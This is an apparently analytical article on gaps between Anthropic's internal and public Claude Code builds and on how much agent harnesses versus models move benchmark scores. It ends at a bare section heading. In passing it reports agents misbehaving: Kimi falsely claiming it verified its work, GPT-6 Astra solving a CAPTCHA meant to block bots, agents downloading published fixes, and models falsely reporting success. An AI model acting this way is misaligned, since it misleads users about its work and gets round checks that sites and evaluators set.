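Anthropic confirmed in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that many of its staff used a different version of Claude Code from its customers. The company had investigated complaints from March and April 2026 that Claude's work had got worse. It promised to have more employees use the exact public version instead of the one for testing new features. It also planned to improve the code-review tool that staff use and release the improved version to customers.

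When staff use a different version from the public, the company can find it harder to reproduce bugs. On March 26, Anthropic changed Claude Code to discard old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it discard reasoning on every later turn, so Claude kept working without its reasons for earlier choices. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause. An internal-only experiment made the bug harder to reproduce, and an unrelated display change hid it in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version.

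The evidence on particular features comes from the press and from people who read the leaked code. The Hacker News and InfoQ both describe Kairos, an unreleased mode in which Claude Code would keep running in the background and start tasks without waiting for the user. A related process, autoDream, would merge duplicate notes in the agent's memory and remove contradictions. For example, if an agent had recorded two locations for the same training data, it could work out which was current before the next session.

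Customers also had memory, but the automatic tidying was unreleased. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes how Claude writes notes for later sessions, and paper-clips-net (2026), an unofficial digest of release notes, dates a version of this feature to February.

Claims about coordinating several agents have the same problem. yitianlian reports that only the staff version contained a "coordinator mode" and tools for managing groups of agents. But Product Compass reproduces a post from February 5, almost two months before the leak, that announced a research preview of agent teams. Customers who tried the preview could already use a lead agent to delegate work to others in parallel. The staff system may have been better, or it may just have been a different one under test.

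A stricter requirement to check results would probably matter more to a researcher, since a false report that a script works can waste hours of computing time, but the evidence for this difference is the weakest. In *The Claude Code Leak*, oldeucryptoboi claims that the staff version ran type checks and linters before it reported a task as done, while the public version reported success once it had written the code. The article also says that Anthropic withheld from customers a fix for false claims by the model, although the standard model made them 29% to 30% of the time.

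*Inside Claude Code* instead attributes that rate of about 30% to the eighth version of a model codenamed Capybara, compared with 16.7% for an earlier version. If that is right, the extra instructions may have been a temporary fix for a model that staff were testing, and customers with a better-behaved model would have had less need for them. In any case, customers can tell Claude Code to run the tests before reporting success by adding that instruction to the file of standing instructions it reads.

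Nobody has published a measurement of how much any of these differences improves an agent's work. The nearest figure comes from Anthropic's investigation. On April 16, the company added a prompt instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. When engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. A single instruction can therefore have a measurable effect that the developer's usual tests miss, but this one made the public product worse, and its effect is not evidence about the staff features.

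The value of extra instructions also changes with the model. Willison reports the Claude Code team as saying that it recently cut the system prompt by 80%, and that long lists of prohibitions can worsen the newest models' results. Stricter instructions may not give staff an advantage now, even if they did in March.

### How long customers waited

Several features from the leaked code have since reached customers. The table measures each delay from March 31, when the leak revealed the features. Anthropic must have started work on them before then, so the full delays were longer. The code doesn't show whether or when staff began using each feature.

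| Feature | Evidence from the leak | Public release | Time after leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraplan, which drafts plans in the cloud | Press (InfoQ) | Preview, April 6–10 | 6–10 days |
| Push notifications from the agent | Press (The Hacker News) | April 15 | 15 days |
| Forked subagents, optional | One reader (yitianlian) | About April 22 | About 3 weeks |
| Forked subagents, on by default | One reader (yitianlian) | August 10–14 | About 19 weeks |
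| Kairos, as a complete background mode | Press (InfoQ, The Hacker News) | None under that name by September 11 | Over 23 weeks |

Ultraplan lets a user start a plan from the terminal, comment on it in a browser, and run it in the cloud or locally. Anthropic's *What's new* (2026) dates its early preview to the week of April 6, so the leak probably revealed it just before launch. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) gives the date for push notifications.

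Forked subagents took longer to become a standard part of the product. A forked subagent inherits the main agent's whole conversation instead of starting afresh, and can reuse the computation already done on it. According to the release notes titled *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117*, customers could now enable forked subagents "on external builds", which suggests that internal builds already had them. Anthropic made them the default for interactive sessions in August. Customers who enabled the feature when the release notes came out could therefore have had it about 16 weeks before those who kept the default settings.

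Kairos is harder to date because Anthropic has released similar abilities separately. Anthropic's *Week 15 · April 6–10, 2026* (2026) describes the Monitor tool, which watches a process in the background and passes new events to the agent as they happen. Anthropic suggests using it to follow a training run. A week later, customers could also start cloud agents on a schedule or in response to an event on GitHub. These tools cover a good part of what the press described, although the user still has to set them up.

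Dynamic workflows, which Anthropic released in late May, about eight weeks after the leak, may be a successor to coordinator mode. Anthropic says that Claude can now write a script that runs tens to hundreds of subagents in parallel and checks their work, but it has not said whether this grew out of the leaked mode. Tessl, a company that makes tools for coding agents, reported that users had seen references to autoDream before it was an official feature. Anthropic's weekly summaries up to September 11 don't mention autoDream, but they cover only notable changes, so Anthropic could have released it quietly.

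The features that can be dated fairly confidently all reached customers within about three weeks, at least as a preview or an option. Much of the known gap in features was therefore a delay, which was short for customers willing to try new settings. There is no reason to expect other differences to disappear, because they involve tools that would be of little use outside the company. These include OpenAI's data agent and, according to yitianlian, the private settings and custom linters that Claude Code loads when it runs inside Anthropic's main code repository.

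The leak also shows only what Anthropic had built by the end of March. By mid-August, Claude Code had gone from version 2.1.88 to 2.1.232, and staff had presumably begun testing features built after the leak.

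## How far can a change of harness move the same model's score?

Outsiders can't run an internal harness, but many researchers have run the same model in several public ones, and their results give a rough idea of how much a better internal harness could add. Some studies find gaps of more than 30 points for the same model, while others find gaps of one or two. Most of the large gaps involve a weak harness, or one that suits a particular model badly. The gap between two mature harnesses is usually a few points, often no larger than the gap between two runs of the same harness.

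### The case that the harness matters most

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the harness often affects the score more than the model does on long tasks, among models of similar ability. They treat the harness as the controller of a feedback loop. The model works only from the prompt that the harness assembles, so it can correct a mistake only if the harness returns some sign of it.

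They name three properties of this loop. Stability means that the agent, on average, gets no further from its goal as it works. Context drift is how far the context window's contents move from the original task. Control lag is the number of steps between the harness detecting a problem and the model receiving a signal it can act on. If a file edit fails and the model gets the error five steps later, it may have spent those steps building on a change that was never made. They argue that a better model makes fewer mistakes but can't make up for missing feedback.

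This probably goes too far, because a model can do some of the controller's work. Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on most of its shell commands in PI, the harness whose shell has no default limit. The model got its best score in PI on two of their three benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues propose ways to measure their three properties but haven't yet measured them, so their theory is a plausible but untested explanation of harness effects.

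In public leaderboard results for SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of long software tasks, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in one standard harness. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points, from 45.9% to 55.4%, when it moved from that harness to Claude Code. These figures can't isolate the cause of the gain, because different teams built the harnesses with different engineering budgets.

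### Splitting a score into model, harness and interaction

To compare the two influences, Zhang and colleagues split the variation in scores into three parts: the average effect of the model, the average effect of the harness, and the model–harness interaction, which is whatever those averages leave unexplained. For model $m$ in harness $h$,

$$\text{score}_{mh} = \text{overall average} + \text{model effect}_m + \text{harness effect}_h + \text{interaction}_{mh}.$$

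Figures from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which tests models and harnesses on nine benchmarks, provide a simple example. These figures are for tasks from a small version of SWE-bench Verified.

| | SWE-agent | HAL Generalist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 34% | 51% |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 12% | 29% |
| Average | 57% | 23% | 40% |

The two models' averages are 11 points above and below the overall average of 40%, and the two harnesses' averages are 17 points above and below it. Adding the effects for Claude in SWE-agent gives 40 + 11 + 17 = 68, which is exactly its score, and the other three scores also match. The interaction is therefore zero. Squaring the effects gives their contributions to the variance:

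$$11^2 + 17^2 + 0^2 = 121 + 289 + 0 = 410.$$

The harness accounts for 289 of the 410, or about 70%, and the model for the other 30%.

The effect is real, but the two harnesses are not equally suited to these tasks, which require finding and editing code in software repositories. SWE-agent was built for that work, while HAL Generalist is a general-purpose harness and is weak at it. The zero interaction between model and harness is also partly luck. A third model, o4-mini, lost nearly 48 points between the same two harnesses, while the other two each lost 34, so including it would produce an interaction.

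Li and colleagues got very different results on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks. Out of 63 tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in OpenHands and 19 in PI, while GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in OpenHands and 38 in PI. Relative to the average of 31 tasks, the model effect is ±3.5, the harness effect is ±2.5, and the interaction between model and harness is ±6, larger than either. The models solved five more tasks in OpenHands than in PI on average, but choosing OpenHands for GPT-6 Astra on that basis would have meant solving seven fewer.

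The usual remedy is what Zhang and colleagues call a locked-harness protocol, in which evaluators run every model in one specified harness, as one SWE-bench leaderboard does with mini-SWE-agent. This makes a comparison of models fairer, but the ranking holds only for that harness. On Terminal-Bench, Claude scored 8 points higher than GPT in OpenHands but 30 points lower in PI. The alternative is a factorial protocol, which runs at least two models in at least two harnesses and reports all three parts of the variation.

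### A factorial experiment with three harnesses

Zhang and colleagues ran a factorial experiment of their own with three models and 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They wrote three harnesses that differ in how much feedback and control they provide:

- The *minimal* harness adds every step to the history, lists all its tools with long descriptions and never retries a failed tool call.
- The *improved* harness summarises older steps, offers fewer tools, and retries failed calls.
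- The *full* harness also checks the agent's work at each step, looks for repeated actions and can return to an earlier state.

Each figure below is the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over two runs.

| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the harness moved each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved it by at most 5. The average variance across harnesses was 7.8 times the average variance across models. Both averages include the interaction between harness and model. When that is separated out, the harness accounts for about 88% of the variance, the model for 3% and the interaction for 9%.

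The logs suggest that feedback from the full harness helped the model. The harness caught failed edits and test commands that had run no tests, so the model had a chance to correct them. In the minimal harness, an agent often found a plausible fix but ran out of steps, lost track of earlier evidence or broke something else.

The 88% figure is harder to generalise because the experiment combined very similar models with deliberately different harnesses. The team chose the three models because they had scored within a point of each other on a coding leaderboard. This was reasonable, since their claim covers only comparable models, but it limited how much the choice of model could affect the scores. They also report that two models swapped places in six of nine comparisons between harnesses. Three of those six swaps depend on a lead of half a point, which is one extra task solved in one of the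 two runs.

### Comparisons of established harnesses

Four other studies each compared three harnesses that people already use, and mostly found smaller gaps. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, then ran three models on the 642 that remained. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) used 100 investment-banking tasks that take a banker five hours on average. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) used 50 command-line tasks. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026), agents had to speed up 65 slow systems made of many connected services.

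| Study | Model | Lowest and highest score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | 95.6–96.6% | 0.9 |
| | Kimi K3 | 96.0–97.7% | 1.7 |
| | Inkling | 84.1–91.6% | 7.5 |
| Lau and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.9–53.2 | 0.3 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 54.5–56.7 | 2.2 |
| Vats and Golev | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48–50% | 2 |
| | MiniMax M2.5 | 38–46% | 8 |
| Zhang, Guan and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | 38.3–42.0 | 3.7 |
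| | Qwen3.7-Max | 31.8–39.4 | 7.6 |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.4–29.8 | 6.4 |

The banking results are the most convincing evidence that a harness can make very little difference to a score. Lau and colleagues ran each combination three times and graded each task on an average of about 150 criteria, so one unlucky failure barely affects the total. The harness affected running time more. GPT-5.2 took about 30 minutes per task in OpenHands and 16 in OpenCode, and scored slightly higher in OpenCode.

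The SWE-Bench Pro V2 results need more caution, because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solve nearly all the tasks. A model that solves 96% can't gain more than four points from any harness. On the 51 tasks that Dan and colleagues classify as hard, Kimi K3 solved between 41 and 45, depending on the harness. Inkling solved between 21 and 32, a range of 22 percentage points. With so few tasks, some of that range is chance, but Inkling also did clearly worse in PI on the full set.

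Dan and colleagues also split the variation in whether individual attempts pass or fail. The choice of task explains 31.7% of it, the model 2.65%, the harness 0.29% and the interaction 0.36%. The remaining 65% is variation between attempts that none of these factors explains. The harness's share looks tiny mainly because individual attempts are so unpredictable, so it is more useful to compare it with the model's share, which is nine times as large.

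In the study of slow systems, a single model's score varies fairly widely between harnesses, but also between runs. GLM in OpenCode scored 46.6, 34.8 and 39.3 in three identical runs. Averaged over the models, no two harnesses differed by more than 3.3 points, which was not statistically significant, while the best model led the worst by 12.7. Adding one tool appeared to matter more than changing the whole harness. Qwen's score in Claude Code rose from 39.4 to 47.7 when the team gave it a profiler, which measures where a system spends its time. This result comes from a single run, but it fits the feedback argument, because agents had often made correct changes to parts of the system that weren't causing the delay.

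### A 40-fold difference in tokens

Vats and Golev are best known for finding that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, another open-source harness. With Qwen, OpenCode used about 1.15 million tokens per solved task and Goose about 28,000. Both took a similar number of turns, so the difference must come from how much text each turn involved or how each harness counts tokens.

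Differences in how the harnesses count tokens may explain much of the 40-fold gap between Goose and OpenCode. The totals imply that Goose used only about 750 tokens per turn with Qwen, which is surprisingly few for a harness that has to supply instructions, tools and history each time. Vats and Golev took the counts from the harnesses themselves, and list differences in accounting as a limitation. In a larger comparison, *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 19,000 tokens per request for Goose, and OpenCode used only 1.3 times as many tokens per task as Goose. The tasks and models were different, but a true 40-fold gap seems unlikely to shrink that much.

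There is good evidence for smaller differences in cost. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) found that the most expensive of three harnesses cost three to four times as much as the cheapest with GLM-5.3-Flash, but under 10% more with Claude Opus 5.5. The instructions and tool descriptions sent with every step take up 16,600 tokens in Claude Code and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. But mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because the model took more steps in that harness and the history kept growing.

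### Is the gap larger than a rerun?

A gap of a few points between two harnesses means little if rerunning the same harness produces a similar gap. To test this, Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified, then repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, a typical rerun changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks. Changing the harness also changed 13%, and changing the model changed 26%. Total scores change less because some tasks go from fail to pass while others go from pass to fail.

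No harness was consistently best. Each had the top score with two models, and two harnesses tied for the top score with the seventh. Liu and Han also ran four of the models on 445 easier tasks, which gave 12 pairwise comparisons between harnesses. In eight of them, the 90% interval ruled out a difference of more than five points.

One of their results shows how a single run can mislead. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses finished within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. No difference was significant over both runs together, so a team that had made only the second run could have published a harness effect that the combined data did not support.

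Some pairings produced larger gaps. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses on the larger set. OpenCode doesn't continue a response that reaches the limit on output length, and 34 of its runs ended that way, 33 of which failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit and reran the affected tasks, passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. The improvement could be chance, but it suggests that users could close part of the gap by raising the limit. OpenCode also produced the largest lead in the study, 14 points over mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, but that lead was under two points on the larger set.

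### Why the studies disagree

The quality of the worst harness explains much of the disagreement. HAL's 34-point gaps come from a harness poorly suited to the tasks, and the minimal harness of Zhang and colleagues was weak by design. Liu and Han cite a more extreme case, in which one harness scored 19.1% with a bare-bones connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one, a gap that mostly measures the quality of the connection. Studies that compare more harnesses are also more likely to include a bad one. In Harness-Bench, which tested seven, Nanobot had the lowest score with six of the ten models. Without Nanobot, the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, falls from 6.6 points to 3.3.

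The choice of models matters just as much when a study reports shares of variance. The table applies the same split to each study's average scores.

| Scores | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAL, 2 models × 2 harnesses | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 3 × 3 | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| Li and colleagues, Claude and GPT in OpenHands and PI | 22% | 11% | 66% |
| Li and colleagues, all 5 models × 4 harnesses | 88% | 2% | 10% |
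| Dan and colleagues, 3 × 3 | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Yao and colleagues, 10 × 7 | 51% | 11% | 38% |

The two rows for Li and colleagues come from the same benchmark. The second row adds both models and harnesses, but the added models account for nearly all of the change. With only OpenHands and PI, adding the three weaker models already raises the model's share of the variance from 22% to 89%. A claim that the harness explains most of the variance, or almost none, therefore means little without the list of models. The interaction column also includes some random variation, especially in studies that ran each combination only once.

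Budgets and other limits can also create gaps between harnesses. Zhang and colleagues stopped every run after 50 steps. In Liu and Han's tests on the hardest tasks of the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 104 steps in Claude Code and 141 in mini-SWE-agent. A tight limit favours a harness that wastes fewer steps, so part of its advantage might disappear with a larger budget. GPT-5.4's best average in the 50-step experiment was 63.5%. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, solved about 75% of nearly the whole benchmark in mini-SWE-agent, which has none of the full harness's checks. This comparison is loose because Qwen3.8-27B is newer and the task samples differ, but it suggests that all three experimental harnesses were limiting their models' scores.

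Internet access can also make a comparison between harnesses uneven. When Liu and Han first left it on, agents downloaded the published fix in 71% of the runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models. A harness with better web tools could score higher without helping the model solve anything. Liu and Han discarded those runs, and Dan and colleagues also blocked access to everything except the model.

Companies' own figures need extra care because a company can tune its harness and choose which result to publish. Zhang and colleagues list a gain of 14 to 16 points for Grok 4 when it moved from SWE-agent to a harness made by its developer, xAI. That gain is too large to dismiss as noise, though tuning may account for some of it. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, advertises that its own harness scores 2.4 points higher than Claude Code. That difference could be noise, since Liu and Han cite a study in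 which ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points.

### Do harness effects shrink as models improve?

If newer models can work around a harness's faults, harness effects should shrink and an internal harness would matter less with each new model. In Harness-Bench, the broadest test of this idea, Yao and colleagues ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general office and software tasks. Models with higher average scores tended to vary less between harnesses. The rank correlation was −0.76, where −1 would mean that every stronger model varied less than every weaker one.

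The weakest model, Qwen3.8-27B, had by far the largest gap, from 25.9 in Goose to 65.1 in OpenCode. It kept trying to call a file-reading tool that Goose lacks, while the other, stronger models made up for the missing tool by reading the same files through the shell. A single pairing like this can dominate an average. Leaving Qwen out reduces the interaction's share of the variance from 38% to about 17%.

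The correlation is still −0.67 without Qwen, but the other nine models don't follow the pattern consistently. Their gaps range from 5.0 to 9.5 points. GPT-5.6 Sol has a larger gap than the two weaker GPT-5.6 models, and Kimi K3 has a larger gap than Gemma-4-31B, which scores well below it. Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, so chance also affects the order of the gaps.

How far a harness moves a score also depends on how the benchmark awards credit. Harness-Bench gives partial credit for each completed part of a task, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score on that measure is fairly steady across harnesses. But the share of tasks it finished completely ranged from 23% in Claude Code to 32% in Hermes. For GLM-5.3, that share varied by 13.5 points. The choice of harness may therefore matter much more to a researcher who needs every part of an analysis to be right than to one who can use a half-finished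 analysis.

Other studies don't show a steady decline. The banking study found tiny gaps between harnesses with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, which are older than most of the models in Harness-Bench. On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5's score varied by 27 points across four harnesses and GPT-6 Astra's by 11. The score of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the weakest model tested, varied by only 6 points because it solved almost nothing with any harness. Harness effects can be largest when a model solves some of the tasks but not nearly all of them. As models improve, the gaps on an old benchmark will shrink because scores approach 100%, but they can reappear when the same models attempt harder tasks.

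## Do developers' own harnesses beat generic open ones?

Developers' own harnesses show no consistent advantage in most direct comparisons. They beat weak generic harnesses, sometimes by a wide margin, but some generic harness usually scores about as well with the same Claude or GPT model. Anthropic and OpenAI can tune their harnesses to their own models and try new models in them before anyone else has access. If this tuning and early testing matter a lot, Claude Code should get more out of Claude than a generic harness does, and Anthropic's internal version might do better still.

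### METR's tests of Claude Code and Codex

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that an agent should complete half the time. METR usually measures this with two generic harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. Developers have put a lot of work into making their own harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, good at software engineering, so some readers suspected that METR's harnesses were holding the models back. In February 2026, METR checked this by running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex.

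METR's ReAct harness is a simple loop. In Triframe, one subagent suggests a strategy, several others propose actions in parallel, and a third group rates the proposals before the top-rated action runs. Codex is close to ReAct but has a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code is also a simple loop, although its main agent can start subagents to search the code or plan the next steps. Both native harnesses give the model much longer instructions than METR's do, including advice to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

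METR compared the native harnesses with results it already had for Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. Its preliminary measurements suggested that each model did better in that harness than in METR's other generic one. Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 had 16 million, regardless of harness. METR also looked for technical faults in tasks where a native harness did much worse. In some of these tasks, the scoring code had rejected correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored those runs.

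METR compared the time horizons using a bootstrap, which estimates how much a result depends on the particular tasks in the test. This involves repeatedly drawing tasks at random from the original set, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculating both time horizons each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, about what two equally good harnesses would produce. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which leans towards Triframe, but neither difference was statistically significant.

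These percentages measure how often one harness came out ahead, not by how much. METR's time horizons are also imprecise. Its estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, was 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350. Running both harnesses on the same tasks removes some of this uncertainty, because a hard task is usually hard in either harness. Even so, METR's test would probably have missed an advantage of 10% or 20%.

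Opus 4.5's results in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by the end of its token budget, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, four times as many. The time horizon barely changed.

Some of the failures came from working without a user. GPT-5 in Codex often finished with a short report and an offer to do more, such as committing its changes, although nobody was there to accept. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. METR suspects that the model was reluctant to reopen items it had ticked off its list. Another task limited how many times the agent could query a function, and in several runs Opus 4.5 used most of its queries in an automated script that never printed the results.

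METR finds the overall result unsurprising, because people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and often check on the work. A to-do list helps a user notice a bad plan early, but nobody reads it in an unattended test. The result therefore applies better to an agent running overnight than to one working alongside a researcher.

METR also says its connections to the native harnesses were still rough, and it thinks extra instructions not to give up early could have helped moderately. Another limit it lists is that it tested GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, which might suit Codex much better. METR doubts that switching models would more than double the time horizon, but that leaves room for a large gain. Its earlier trials with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max found no major improvement from native harnesses either.

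### Native harnesses with newer models

In a newer comparison, Li and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, GPT-6 Astra in Codex, and both models in OpenHands, PI, openJiuwen and DeepSeek Harness. The benchmarks were TUA-Bench (120 general terminal tasks), ALE-CLI (99 professional tasks) and Terminal-Bench 4 (63 tasks). The table gives scores out of 100, and its last column averages the scores from the four other harnesses.

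| Benchmark | Native pairing | Native score | Best other harness | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TUA-Bench | Claude Code, Claude | 68.9 | 65.4 (openJiuwen) | 61.9 |
| | Codex, GPT | 63.7 | 66.4 (openJiuwen) | 64.3 |
| ALE-CLI | Claude Code, Claude | 54.3 | 53.1 (OpenHands) | 49.5 |
| | Codex, GPT | 56.3 | 58.5 (PI) | 54.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | Claude Code, Claude | 49.2 | 57.1 (OpenHands) | 40.9 |
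| | Codex, GPT | 55.6 | 60.3 (PI) | 54.0 |

Another harness beat the native one in four of the six comparisons. This is a demanding test because it compares the native harness with the best of four others, chosen after the scores were known. That harness's lead may be partly luck, and a researcher choosing in advance wouldn't know which one to pick. Compared with the average of the other four, Claude Code scored 5 to 8 points higher on every benchmark, while Codex was always within 2 points. Claude Code was therefore a good default for Claude, and Codex was a fairly ordinary choice for GPT.

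The Terminal-Bench differences are also small. OpenHands solved five more tasks than Claude Code, and PI solved three more than Codex. Li and colleagues counted only one run per task and didn't measure how much results vary between runs. Liu and Han found that rerunning the same harness changes about as many outcomes as switching to another, so leads this small could be due to chance.

Li and colleagues also tested another native pairing, DeepSeek V4 Pro with DeepSeek Harness. The model's score with this harness was the lowest of four on TUA-Bench and ALE-CLI. It was the highest on Terminal-Bench 4, but only by one task, with six solved. The harness was an early release, so these results may be a poor guide to what DeepSeek could eventually build, but developing both the model and the harness clearly didn't guarantee a good fit.

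On Terminal-Bench 4, each native harness was the cheapest of the five for its model. Claude Code cost about $12.40 per task and Codex about $4.60, although OpenHands and PI, the two that scored higher, cost nearly the same. On ALE-CLI, Claude Code was the most expensive harness for Claude, at about $5.80 per task compared with $3.30 for PI.

### Why the choice of opponent matters

On Terminal-Bench 4, whether developers' own harnesses beat generic ones depends on which generic harness is paired with which model. Claude Code beat PI by 19 points but lost to OpenHands by 8, while Codex beat OpenHands by 6 but lost to PI by 5. A test with only one generic harness could therefore have favoured either side. These results reflect the interaction between model and harness, which accounts for about two thirds of the variance when Claude and GPT run in OpenHands and PI.

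### What the generic harnesses got right and wrong

Judging from the logs, much of a harness's fit seems to come from ordinary engineering choices. In one TUA-Bench task, Kimi K3 had to edit an image with GIMP. It left out the command that closes GIMP, so the program kept waiting for input. The PI harness had no default time limit, so the call blocked the agent until the task's 40-minute deadline. In openJiuwen, Kimi made the same mistake, but the harness stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi then found the missing command, confirmed that GIMP had already saved the image, and passed after 11 minutes in total.

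Malformed tool calls produced a similar difference. OpenHands stopped 55 runs for repeating a failed action, and only one of them scored above zero. In 48 of these runs, Kimi repeatedly sent an edit request without the required content. Kimi avoided this loop in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files. Li and colleagues recommend that harnesses return a structured error and warn the model before ending a run.

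Harnesses also differ in what they do when a model's reply reaches the length limit. PI ends the run, while openJiuwen keeps the partial reasoning and prompts the model to continue. Of the 100 runs that resumed this way, 48 scored above zero. These features are probably part of the reason Kimi scores 6 to 11 points higher in openJiuwen than in its next-best harness. Outsiders can add all of them without access to the model's weights or training data, because they can see from ordinary logs which mistakes a model tends to make.

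A harness is less able to help when the model checks its work against the wrong standard. In 35 of its 45 failures on Terminal-Bench 4 in openJiuwen, Kimi ended by reporting that it had verified every requirement. One task was to design a game console whose video output matched a reference exactly. Kimi compared one frame of the console's output with a different frame produced by its own model of the console, found no mismatch, and reported success. openJiuwen then prompted it to check again, and Kimi repeated the same faulty test for seven more turns.

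openJiuwen sent this request on 54 of Kimi's 63 Terminal-Bench tasks, but it didn't decide the outcome in any of the matched runs that Li and colleagues read. This is relevant to the stricter checking that some readers of the Claude Code leak attributed to the staff version. A reminder to verify probably adds little unless the harness also returns new evidence, such as the output of a type checker.

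Higher scores don't always mean behaviour that a user would want. In one TUA-Bench task, GPT-6 Astra reached a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block bots. In three harnesses, it stopped and asked the user to complete the test. In PI and DeepSeek Harness, the run ended there with a score of zero. openJiuwen twice sent a generic message to continue, and the model then installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version and finished the task. openJiuwen scored higher as a result, but many users would prefer an agent that stops at a CAPTCHA.

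### Do private tasks give a different answer?

If public tasks appear in a model's training data, the model may already know the solutions, which could hide differences between harnesses. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared developers' own harnesses with a generic one on private code and recent programming-contest problems. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Anthropic's Agent SDK and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex SDK. Each model also ran in the generic harness, deepagents, on the same 80 tasks, usually twice per task.

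Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of tasks in its native harness and 50.0% in deepagents. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in its native harness and 54.4% in deepagents. The native harness was 1.25 points behind for Claude (95% interval −10.0 to +7.5) and 1.25 points ahead for GPT (−4.4 to +6.9). Both intervals include a moderate advantage for either harness. The tasks were also not a random sample, because Arjmandi included every task on which the two native pairings had disagreed in an earlier screening, which raised the share of such tasks from 9% to 30%.

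Claude's average combines two large differences in opposite directions. The native harness trailed by 9.0 points on 61 tasks from private codebases and led by 23.7 points on 19 contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data, and 19 problems is a small sample, so the pattern needs a new test. If it holds, a harness that does well on short, self-contained puzzles could still be the wrong choice for a researcher's existing codebase. GPT-5.5 solved every contest problem in both harnesses, so its scores can't support or contradict the pattern.

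The native harnesses were clearly faster. With both models, the median completed run took about a third less time in the native harness. Claude reached the 20-minute limit in 32 of its 160 runs in deepagents, compared with one in the native harness. Arjmandi graded whatever code existed at the limit, and 11 of those 32 runs passed.

The native harnesses were also cheaper in Arjmandi's comparison, but this result is less certain. Based on recorded usage, deepagents cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task with Claude, and 1.2 times as much with GPT. Some Claude runs ended without a usage record, so the true ratio for Claude could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3, depending on which harness used the unrecorded tokens. An earlier version of the paper reported much larger ratios because its software counted cached tokens twice for deepagents. On AI research tasks, *Beyond Final Scores* (2026)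 also found similar best scores in native harnesses and the generic OpenCode.

### When a native harness wins easily

*ClawsBench* (2026), which tests agents on office work in simulated workspaces, found a much larger advantage for native harnesses. It compared them with a generic harness, OpenClaw, first with no added guidance and then with written skills for the work and a general prompt.

| Model and native harness | Native lead without added guidance | Native lead with added guidance |
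|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini CLI | 2 points | 2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 10 points | 5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 17 points | 1 point |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 29 points | 6 points |

Most of the lead disappeared once both harnesses had the same written guidance. *ClawsBench* suggests that native harnesses already supply some of this guidance, for example through built-in tool definitions. A user who installs a generic harness and adds nothing could therefore see a large gap that a few pages of instructions would mostly close. The native harnesses scored higher but were not safer. Without added guidance, GPT-5.4's rate of unsafe actions was 10 points higher in Codex than in OpenClaw.

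### Claude Code's 9.5-point lead on SWE-Bench Pro

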